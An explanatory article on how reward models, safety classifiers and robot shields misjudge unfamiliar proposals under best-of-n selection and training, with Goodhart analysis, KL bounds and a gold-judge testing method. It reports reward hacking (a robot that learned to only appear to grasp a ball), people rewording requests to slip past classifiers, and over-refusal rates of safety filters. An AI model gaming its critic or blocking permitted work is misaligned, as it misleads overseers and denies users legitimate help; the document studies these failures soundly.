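# When a veto model is out of distribution on the proposals it judges

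## Generators, critics and three ways a proposal can be unfamiliar

Many AI systems combine two models. A generator proposes something, such as an answer to a question or a movement of a robot arm. A critic then scores each proposal, and the system uses the scores to pick the best one or to block bad ones. Critics go by many names, including reward model, verifier, safety classifier and safety filter. Developers train critics on examples, so their scores are most reliable on proposals that resemble those examples. A proposal that comes from a different distribution than the training data is "out of distribution", and a critic can badly misjudge it with no outward sign of error.

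The proxy score is the number a critic assigns to a proposal. It stands in for true quality, which is how well the proposal meets the standard people care about, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a robot knocks something over. Developers train critics because true quality is usually too slow or too expensive to measure while the system is running. In a test, they can approximate it with a gold judge, a more expensive and more trusted check such as an answer key or an expert's verdict.

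### Three systems with a critic

The simplest use of a critic is reranking. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot's generator draws n answers to the same question, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, place it among several ways to improve a language model's answers by using more computation at run time, without changing the model's weights. In a typical experiment, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer grade-school maths problems up to 512 times each, and a separate reward model chose the answer to submit.

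Safety classifiers block proposals instead of ranking them. Anthropic runs several alongside its Claude Fable 5 model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for help with a restricted biology task, or when the model is about to produce something harmful. When a classifier detects either, a less capable model, Opus 5, takes over before or during the answer. The classifiers also check the files and search results that the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

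In robotics the critic is often a shield, a module that replaces proposed actions it rates unsafe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one for a robot arm playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower without toppling it. The generator here is a person steering the arm remotely, but the shield works the same way with an automated policy. The shield first predicts the outcome of each proposed movement with a world model, which is a learned simulator. A second learned function then rates how close the predicted situation is to an unavoidable failure. If the rating clears a small threshold, the arm carries out the movement. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over. The training data cannot contain every way for the tower to fall, so the shield will eventually have to rate a movement whose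 outcome the world model predicts badly.

### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers, in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source.

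The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of r₁ and the other answer a score of r₂, the formula puts the probability of that preference at

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. Developers often build the reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number.

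The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change any probability, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. The comparisons also contain no direct information about kinds of answers that no annotator saw.

Developers commonly evaluate a reward model by measuring how often it picks the better of two answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, formalise this as the average disagreement between the learned score and true quality over two answers drawn at random from the generator. They assume this error is small because reward models train on "typical" outputs. Even under that assumption, they find that best-of-n can select high-scoring but poor answers when n is large.

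Suppose that one answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes it the worst kind of answer, but the reward model scores these flawed answers above all others. Two random answers include a flawed one only about 2% of the time, so the model can still order roughly 98% of pairs correctly and would look excellent on a benchmark. But if it chooses the best of 64 random answers, there is a 47% chance that at least one is flawed, in which case it will choose a flawed answer.

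The same arithmetic holds for any reward model. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, about half of all selections come from the top 1% of scores. Accuracy averaged over all answers is therefore a poor guide to accuracy among the top-scoring ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. An incorrect answer can be selected even when incorrect answers have a lower average score, provided their scores vary enough.

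The evidence on how often this happens in practice is fairly reassuring. Gui and colleagues examined public sets of answers across several tasks and reward models, and found that failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in code generation. However, those sets held 32 answers per prompt, so this result doesn't rule out failures that appear only with more candidates.

### Three sources of unfamiliarity

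A critic can meet unfamiliar proposals for three quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

One way is selection from a fixed generator, as in the made-up case above. Yu and colleagues argue that best-of-n declines at large n because the reward model is a reasonable guide on typical answers, but larger n selects more atypical ones, which score highly because of spurious patterns. Here "out of distribution" is a matter of degree. Each of the 64 candidates is an ordinary sample from the generator, with the same 1% chance of being flawed, so a filter that inspected them one at a time would find nothing rarer than a one-in-a-hundred answer. Increasing n leaves the distribution of candidates unchanged but moves the distribution of winners a little further each time.

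Selection can do damage even when the critic is no worse at judging the winners than anything else. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator to choose among proposed robot actions. In one condition, they added the same kind of random error to the predicted object positions for every candidate. On some tasks, the chosen action's proxy score rose with more candidates while its true score fell. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor candidates whose scores were raised by error.

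A second source is mismatch, which occurs when the critic's training data came from a different generator or an older version of the current one. Even a single proposal, with no selection, may then be unlike anything in that data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude from a survey of the field that many reward models become less accurate when the subject of the questions, their difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes. Format is the most relevant of these to mismatch, because a new generator may well lay out its reasoning differently from its predecessor.

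A similar problem arises for shields when their surroundings change. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Existing shields reacted too little, and the car hit an obstacle. One of these shields, designed by Seo and colleagues, is meant to detect unfamiliar situations, but its uncertainty signal stayed low.

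The third source is training or search against the critic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, adjusts the generator to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues warn in their statistical survey that the generator may then drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Best-of-n can only return answers the generator already produces occasionally, but training changes how often it produces them, so an overrated answer that used to appear once in a thousand samples can become the usual one. Khattar and colleagues cite an example in which researchers optimised a robot's policy against a learned visual critic. The robot then acted on the wrong object more often, because the critic scored some of these failures above real successes.

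People can also optimise against a critic by hand, rewording a request until the classifier stops flagging it. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous biology tasks as ordinary research.

Comparing single proposals with selected ones helps to tell the sources apart. If the critic agrees with a gold judge on single proposals but the selected ones get worse as n grows, selection is the likely cause. If the critic is already wrong on single proposals, mismatch or training against the critic is more likely, and the history of the two models should show which.

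| Source | Is a single random proposal already unfamiliar? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Selection from a fixed generator | Usually not; only the winner is unusual | Estimating how far selection shifts the output; setting n by testing against a gold judge; selecting less sharply; lowering the scores of proposals unlike the critic's training data |
| Mismatch between critic and generator | Often | Testing the critic on current proposals; resetting thresholds when traffic changes; retraining the critic on the new generator's outputs |
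| Training or search against the critic | Often, and more so as optimisation continues | Limiting drift from the original generator; retraining the critic on proposals it overrated |

### Rankings, vetoes and their errors

A critic that ranks candidates only has to get their order right, and it always returns one, even when all n are bad. A veto is a yes-or-no decision about a single proposal, so it needs a threshold. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero point, so developers who want to use one as a veto have to set the threshold separately, using examples they know are good or bad.

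A veto can fail by letting a bad proposal through (false acceptance) or by blocking a good one (false rejection). *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports both error rates for Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta. On an adversarial benchmark, the classifier passed 1,520 of 5,761 harmful prompts, a false acceptance rate of 26%. It blocked 29 of 600 harmless prompts, a false rejection rate of 5%.

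The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here. For a safety classifier, a positive is a block, so a false positive is a false rejection. But for a reward model that labels answers correct or incorrect, a positive is a pass, so a false positive is a false acceptance.

How these rates affect users depends on how many of their prompts are harmful. In the Llama Guard benchmark, nine prompts in ten were harmful, so nearly everything the classifier blocked was harmful. If instead one prompt in a thousand were harmful and both rates stayed the same, the classifier would block about 74 harmful prompts and more than 4,800 harmless ones out of 100,000.

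Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other, but retraining can help a model tell safe and unsafe requests apart. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false rejections because a single false acceptance could be catastrophic. It later retrained the classifier to better separate benign from risky requests, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes the underlying limit for shields. If a shield's internal representation groups safe and unsafe situations together, and the shield makes one decision per group, it must also refuse the safe actions in those groups to refuse all the unsafe ones.

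Extra candidates also affect vetoes and rankings differently. If 10% of a generator's answers are good, and a yes-or-no critic accepts 95% of the good answers and 25% of the bad ones, then about 30% of accepted answers are good, by a formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). That figure is the same whether the system draws five answers or five hundred, as long as it picks at random among those that pass. Drawing more answers only makes it more likely that at least one passes.

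Many systems rank the accepted proposals, though, which makes the number of candidates matter again. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discards every robot action with a predicted safety violation and picks the remaining action with the most predicted progress on the task. With noisy predictions, the rule chose an unsafe action 95 times when it had 5 candidates per decision and 161 times when it had 75 candidates at the same saved moments. Part of that rise may occur because the count excludes decisions where no candidate passed, which are more likely with only 5 candidates. All of the unsafe choices were false acceptances, so a stricter rule based on the same predictions would not have caught them.

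## Estimating how far selection moves proposals from the critic's training data

A designer can estimate how far selection shifts a system's output before running an experiment. The estimate depends only on n for best-of-n, and only on the share of proposals that pass for a veto. Both estimates measure distance from the generator's distribution. If the critic trained on answers from the same generator, they also measure distance from the critic's training data.

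### How much selection can multiply an answer's frequency

If the generator produces an answer with probability p, that answer appears among n candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. Best-of-n can return only one of the candidates, so selection makes an answer at most n times as common as before. The same limit applies to any group of answers, such as all those with a particular flaw.

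An answer's rank determines how close it gets to that limit. Suppose that no two answers share a score, and let u be the fraction of the generator's answers that score below a particular one. A candidate at that rank wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates can be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the frequency of answers at rank u by

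w(u) = n · u^(n−1)

Gui and colleagues base their analysis of best-of-n on this formula. With n = 16, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as common, and those at the 90th percentile become about three times as common. Answers below roughly the 83rd percentile become rarer, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times rarer.

KL divergence reduces all these ratios to one number, the average of log w over the selected answers. It uses natural logarithms, which is why its unit is the nat. The average of log u for a winning answer is −1/n, and therefore

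KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this formula to measure selection pressure in experiments with n as high as 60,000. The KL grows slowly with n. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 2.3 nats, but it can make the rarest top-scoring answers ten times as common. A designer worried about rare failures should therefore look at n as well as the KL.

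The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a simple counterexample. If a generator has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

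The formula is accurate when the generator is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 100 candidates and no answer more likely than one in ten million, the bound is about 0.002 nats. Long chatbot answers usually meet this condition, but multiple-choice answers and small sets of robot actions do not. In those cases the formula overstates the shift, which is the safer direction for an error.

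If a veto accepts a fraction a of proposals, each accepted proposal is 1/a times as common among the accepted proposals as it was among all proposals, so the KL is log(1/a). The table shows the value of a that gives the same KL as each value of n.

| Candidates (n) | Largest possible increase in an answer's frequency | KL from the generator (nats) | A veto with the same KL accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
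| 4 | 4 times | 0.64 | 53% of proposals |
| 16 | 16 times | 1.8 | 16% |
| 100 | 100 times | 3.6 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.9 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 60,000 times | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

Most vetoes have acceptance rates well above the one in the first row. A safety classifier that blocks 5% of ordinary traffic makes the remaining proposals 1.05 times as common, a shift of 0.05 nats, so selection is hardly a concern. But a veto that accepts only the top 1% of scores produces a shift of 4.6 nats, more than best-of-100 does.

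These numbers are useful for comparing values of n, but not for comparing selection with training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the two.

### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose that true quality runs from 0 to 1 and that a generator's answers spread evenly over this range. A critic scores 999 answers in every 1,000 exactly right. The remaining one has a true quality of 0, but the critic scores it above everything else. As in the earlier one-in-a-hundred example, the chance that best-of-n returns a bad answer is the chance of drawing at least one:

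1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If no bad answer appears, the critic picks the best candidate, whose quality averages n/(n + 1). Average true quality is therefore 0.999^n · n/(n + 1).

| Candidates (n) | Chance of returning a bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at 31 candidates. Beyond about 700, the system does worse than if it returned a random answer, even though the critic is right about 99.9% of what the generator produces. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this peak the hacking threshold. In this example it lies near 1/√p, where p is the fraction of answers with the flaw, so if 1% of answers had the flaw, quality would peak at about 10 candidates.

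The best n for average quality may still be too high for safety. At 31 candidates, bad answers are about 30 times as common as without selection. If the flaw is dangerous and the designer wants to return it less than 1% of the time, n has to stay at 10 or below. When these probabilities are small, the largest acceptable n is about the tolerable rate divided by the flaw's frequency without selection.

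A veto that accepts only the top 1% of scores does about as badly as best-of-100. All the bad answers pass, and they make up 10% of what it accepts. If the veto accepts 95% of proposals, the share of bad answers rises only from 0.1% of proposals to 0.105% of those accepted.

The example is the worst case of a more general result from Gui and colleagues. They consider two critics whose scores have the same relation to true quality except in the top fraction δ of scores, and prove that the average quality of the selected answers can differ between the two by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full quality range. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores can therefore change average quality by at most 0.4% of the range at n = 4, but by as much as 63% at n = 1,000. Testing can easily miss such a defect, because even 3,000 random answers have a 5% chance of including none from that top 0.1%.

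Khalaf and colleagues find that as selection pressure rises, true quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They argue that the curve never turns more than once, but Gui and colleagues show that the curve for best-of-n can turn as often as the relation between score rank and true quality does. For example, if the top 0.1% of scores belong to bad answers but the top one in a million belong to good ones, quality could rise, fall and then rise again.

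### From average error to error on the selected answer

Designers rarely know how often each flaw occurs, but they may know the critic's average error. Let Δ be the absolute difference between an answer's proxy score and its true quality, and let e² be the mean of Δ² over the generator's own answers. Two lines then bound the expected error on the answer that best-of-n selects:

E_selected[Δ] = E[w · Δ] ≤ √(E[w²] · E[Δ²])

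E[w²] ≤ n · E[w] = n, so E_selected[Δ] ≤ √(n · e²)

The averages without a subscript are over the generator's own answers. The first line reweights those answers by the ratio w and applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second line follows because w never exceeds n and has an average of 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality in its theory of selection. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) includes the factor √E[w²] in its bound as a measure of distortion, which it balances against the gain in proxy score.

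In the one-in-a-thousand example, Δ is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other, so e² is 0.001. The expected error after selection is the chance of returning a bad answer.

| Candidates (n) | Bound on expected error, √(n · e²) | Actual expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The bound is eight times too high at n = 16 because it has to hold for every critic with the same e², including those whose errors do much more harm under selection. For example, a critic could overrate one answer in 16 by 0.126 and still have an e² of 0.001. If it scored those answers above all others, best-of-16 would return one of them 64% of the time, for an expected error of 0.08. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss from selection grows as fast as the bound, up to logarithmic factors, so e² alone can't give a much better guarantee.

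The square root is still a useful guide to how much more accurate a critic must be to support more selection. Multiplying n by 100 multiplies the bound by 10, so the critic's typical error, e, would have to fall by a factor of 10 to keep the same guarantee.

For a veto that accepts a fraction a of proposals, 1/a replaces n and the bound becomes √(e²/a). If the veto accepts 95% of proposals, the bound is only 3% above e, so its average error on ordinary proposals is a good guide to its average error on those it accepts.

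The calculation requires e² to be measured on answers from the current generator. If the critic's training data came from an older generator, the shift from changing generators multiplies the shift from selection. For example, if a kind of answer made up one in 100,000 of the old generator's outputs and makes up one in 1,000 of the new one's, it is 100 times as common as in the critic's training data before selection, and best-of-16 can make it 1,600 times as common. If the old generator never produced that kind of answer, the ratio has no upper limit and the old e² provides no guarantee.

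The proxy scores also need to be on the same scale as true quality, because stretching a reward model's scores would change e² without changing which answer wins. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* by converting both proxy score and true quality into ranks. Their error measure has an adjustable parameter. At one extreme, the measure equals the mean squared error, and at the other, it equals the square of the largest error on any answer. A designer worried about rare but severe mistakes would also want to know the largest error, although random sampling is a poor way to find it.

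### The winner's curse

The bound applies to errors of any kind, but knowing which kind the critic makes helps predict whether more selection will lower true quality.

The mildest kind is random noise, which produces the winner's curse. Even if bidders in an auction estimate an item's worth correctly on average, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it, so the winner pays too much. Khalaf and colleagues apply the same reasoning to best-of-n, with the critic's scores in place of bids.

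Suppose all candidates are equally good and the critic's scores differ only because of normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score will exceed its true quality by an average of 1.0 with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16 and 3.2 with 1,000. A developer who watched only the critic's scores would see steady improvement as the number of candidates grew, even though the winners' true quality stayed the same.

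In practice candidates differ in quality, so selection favours both quality and noise. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call selecting partly for noise "regressional" Goodhart. They call it "extremal" Goodhart when the relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds at extreme values.

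For the regressional case, Gao and colleagues give a formula that assumes normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise averages zero, it becomes

E[true quality | proxy score s] = μ + (s − μ) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where μ is the generator's average quality. When half the variance in scores comes from quality and half from noise, the fraction is one half. Each point by which an answer's score exceeds the average then predicts only half a point of extra quality.

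If quality and noise in the critic's score each have a standard deviation of 1, the winner of best-of-16 scores 2.5 points above average, but its true quality is only 1.25 points above average. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score is 4.6 points above average and its true quality 2.3. The gap between score and quality widens from 1.25 to 2.3 points, but the selected answers still get better. The noise mainly makes selection less efficient, so this critic needs about 100 candidates to match a perfect critic choosing from 16.

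### Why light-tailed noise alone never lowers true quality

The formula covers only the normal case, but the conclusion holds more widely. Suppose half the answers are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and the critic's score is the quality plus independent noise. An answer with a score of s is then either good with noise of s − 1 or bad with noise of s. The chance that it is good depends on how much rarer noise of s is than noise of s − 1.

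With normal noise, each extra point of noise is harder to get than the last, so a bad answer is very unlikely to reach a high score by luck. The table compares normal noise with Laplace noise, which has exponential tails, and Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails.

| Proxy score | Chance the answer is good, normal noise | Laplace noise | Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
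| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under Laplace noise, each extra point of noise is rarer by the same factor, so a higher score eventually adds no information about whether an answer is good. A higher score makes an answer less likely to be good only under Student-t noise.

Gui and colleagues prove the general version, in which a higher score never predicts lower quality if the noise is independent of quality and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Adding candidates raises the winner's average rank, so true quality cannot fall at any n. Normal and Laplace noise are both log-concave. The condition is slightly stricter than having light tails. It is also necessary, because for any noise that violates it, a higher score predicts lower quality somewhere in the range for some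 pair of quality levels.

Noise of this kind can therefore waste computation but cannot cause overoptimisation. If true quality falls as n rises, the noise must have a different shape or the critic's errors must depend on the answer it judges.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When a critic's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a very high score almost always results from a very large error. The score then contains almost no information about quality, and the selected answers are no better on average than random ones.

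Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a system that accepts only proposals with a score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the accepted proposals returns to the generator's own average. The theorem requires several assumptions:

- The proxy score is the sum of true quality and an error, and the two are independent.
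- True quality has a finite average.
- The error is "subexponential", which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed.
- The tail of true quality is lighter than the tail of the error by a sufficient margin.

They also prove a contrasting result for independent errors with tails somewhat lighter than exponential. If true quality has no upper limit, the average true quality of accepted proposals grows without limit as the threshold rises.

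True quality can be slow to return to average as the number of candidates, n, grows. In simulations, Gui and colleagues drew errors from Student-t distributions and tried up to 512 candidates. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, true quality peaked and then fell in every condition. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although the theory predicts an eventual decline. A designer whose critic has heavy-tailed errors might therefore never see the decline at a realistic n.

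Heavy tails also matter when developers train a generator against a critic. Training often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting generator, in the hope that a generator that stays close to it cannot exploit the critic's errors. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if the generator's proxy scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the critic overrates an answer from the starting generator by more than t points with probability 1/t³. If training raises the share of answers overrated by more than 1,000 points to 1%, the average score rises by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If training instead raises the share overrated by more than one million points to one in 100,000, the average score rises at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With exponential tails, either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

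A generator can therefore score arbitrarily high on average with almost no measurable drift, and if true quality is light-tailed, it will be no better than before. This result doesn't require errors to be independent of quality. It shows that such generators exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both score and KL.

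They note that a bounded reward function would prevent the problem in training. But squeezing scores into a fixed range does not help with best-of-n, because the candidates stay in the same order.

So far, there is little evidence that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 ordinary chatbot outputs looked roughly normally distributed, and results on random text were also mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with very high scores. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that a generator would need about 13 nats of drift to produce it 1% of the time, and doing so would raise the average score by a negligible amount.

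This evidence is indirect because it concerns scores, not errors. Gui and colleagues tried to use only the spread of top scores to predict where selection would do harm, and did no better than chance. Telling good high-scoring answers from bad ones requires some measure of true quality.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold judge for smaller ones and saw true quality fall in experiments, which the Gaussian formula cannot produce. If reward models have light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that those errors are not independent of quality.

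Extremal Goodhart is one form of this dependence. Gao and colleagues give the example of a critic that learns to reward length because its training data contains only answers for which longer is better. Selection then finds answers longer than any in the data, and their scores keep rising with length even though extra length no longer helps. More noise-free training data of the same kind would not fix this, because the critic has already learned the correct relation for the answers it saw. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal effects caused most of the decline in their experiments.

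The one-in-a-thousand critic is also an extremal case. It makes no errors on 99.9% of answers, and the correlation between score and quality reverses only at the very highest scores.

A critic that is right on average at every level of quality can still mislead selection if the size of its errors depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a critic that adds normally distributed noise to the scores of middling answers and scores all others perfectly. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, so true quality levels off, whereas it would keep rising if the noise were independent of quality. Gui and colleagues show that if the noise is greatest for the worst answers, selection eventually favours those answers and true quality drops below that of a random pick. In one simulation where quality fell, the critic still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

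El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They find that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the relationship between error and quality matters. In one of its examples, large errors occur mainly on low-quality outcomes, and optimising the proxy drives true quality to zero.

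For questions with right and wrong answers, there is a rough formula for when the damage begins. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* assumes that correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and that incorrect ones have a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at around

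n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The formula is only a leading-order approximation and does not give the exact peak, but it shows that a designer who misjudged the spread of incorrect answers by 20% could be wrong about the safe number of candidates by a factor of about 400.

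## Testing a critic under selection and setting the number of candidates

Designers rarely know the distribution of a critic's errors, but they can measure how much damage those errors do under selection by running best-of-n offline, scoring the winners with a gold judge, and plotting average true quality against n.

### The gold-judge test

The test has five steps:

1. Collect at least a hundred prompts that resemble the system's real traffic and that the critic did not see in training.
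2. Draw a pool of N answers to each prompt from the current generator, with N several times larger than the largest n under consideration.
3. Score every answer with both the critic and the gold judge.
4. For each n, estimate the average proxy score and the average gold score of the answer that best-of-n would select.
5. Average both estimates over the prompts, plot them against n, and find the n at which the gold score peaks.

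One way to estimate the winner's average score is to draw n answers, keep the winner, and repeat many times. Each repetition uses up n answers, and each new value of n needs fresh ones. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, gives a method that takes much less computation. It treats every possible set of n answers from the pool as a separate run of best-of-n, and it sorts the pool only once.

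Sort the N answers to a prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let gᵢ be the gold score of the answer in position i. The average gold score of the winner is

Q(n) = Σ gᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to i = N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An answer wins a set only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. For the answer in position i, that is true of C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible sets. Putting proxy scores in place of gold scores gives the winner's average proxy score.

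For example, suppose that a pool has four answers with gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, in order of increasing proxy score.

| n | Weight on gold score 0.2 | On 0.5 | On 0.9 | On 0.4 | Average gold score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Quality peaks at n = 2 and is lower at n = 4 than with random selection, because the answer with the highest proxy score is a poor one.

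The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, but it gets noisier as n approaches N. The top-scoring answer has a weight of n/N, so at n = N the estimate for a prompt depends on only one gold score. If the pool is four times as large as n, no answer has more than a quarter of the weight. The binomial coefficients overflow easily in code, so it is simpler to start with n/N for the top answer and work down, multiplying the weight in position i by (i − n)/(i − 1) to get the weight in position i − 1.

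If gold scores are expensive, the judge doesn't need to score every answer. With 1,000 answers per prompt and n = 100, the 30 answers with the highest proxy scores hold about 96% of the weight. Human experts could score those 30 and a random sample of the rest. Each sampled answer would then represent the unscored ones near it.

The designer can also use the same pool to test a veto. For each possible threshold, the designer averages the gold scores of all the answers the critic scores above it. If raising the threshold lowers that average, the critic is unreliable at the top of its range.

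### Reading the curve

Results for a single prompt can be misleading. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 candidates, the critic selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it selected a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. A smooth curve appeared only after they averaged over many prompts.

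For the same reason, the uncertainty in the curve depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of answers. A designer can estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole prompts with replacement and redrawing the curve each time. The highest point of a noisy curve is probably high partly by luck, so choosing it slightly overstates quality, an effect known as the winner's curse. It is safer to choose n on one set of prompts and report quality on another.

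The choice of gold judge matters more than any of this. For maths problems, an answer key is easy to use and nearly perfect. For open-ended answers, developers often use another learned model, which may share the critic's mistakes. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the paper says it should eventually overestimate quality as n grows, because selection would exploit its errors too. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own experiments, in which both critic and judge were reward models. If the judge is too similar to the critic, quality will appear to peak at a higher level and a larger n than it really does, so the designer should have people check some of the answers selected at the largest n.

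Even human judges can be wrong about quality. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to be grasping a ball. A test that used the same people as gold judges would not have found the problem.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot replace the test

Accuracy on held-out pairs is much easier to measure, but it depends little on how the critic ranks the top-scoring answers. A critic that reversed the order of the top 5% of answers and ranked every other pair correctly would still be 99.75% accurate, because only one random pair in 400 has both answers in the top 5%.

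Khalaf and colleagues built critics with a flaw of this kind. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and scored them with a reward model, which they treated as true quality. The critic's scores matched true quality except at the top, where better summaries received lower scores. The flaw covered the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries in different versions. In each case, true quality rose with n and then fell, while the critic's score kept rising. The experiment shows that a critic can be right about almost every summary and still do harm at large n, but it doesn't show how common such critics are, because it used only one prompt and an artificial flaw.

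Average accuracy still has some use. Gao and colleagues compared reward models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. They expected models with the same loss on held-out comparisons to hold up equally well under selection, and found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. Held-out loss may therefore help a developer choose between critics trained in the same way, but it isn't enough to locate the peak.

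### A formula for the curve

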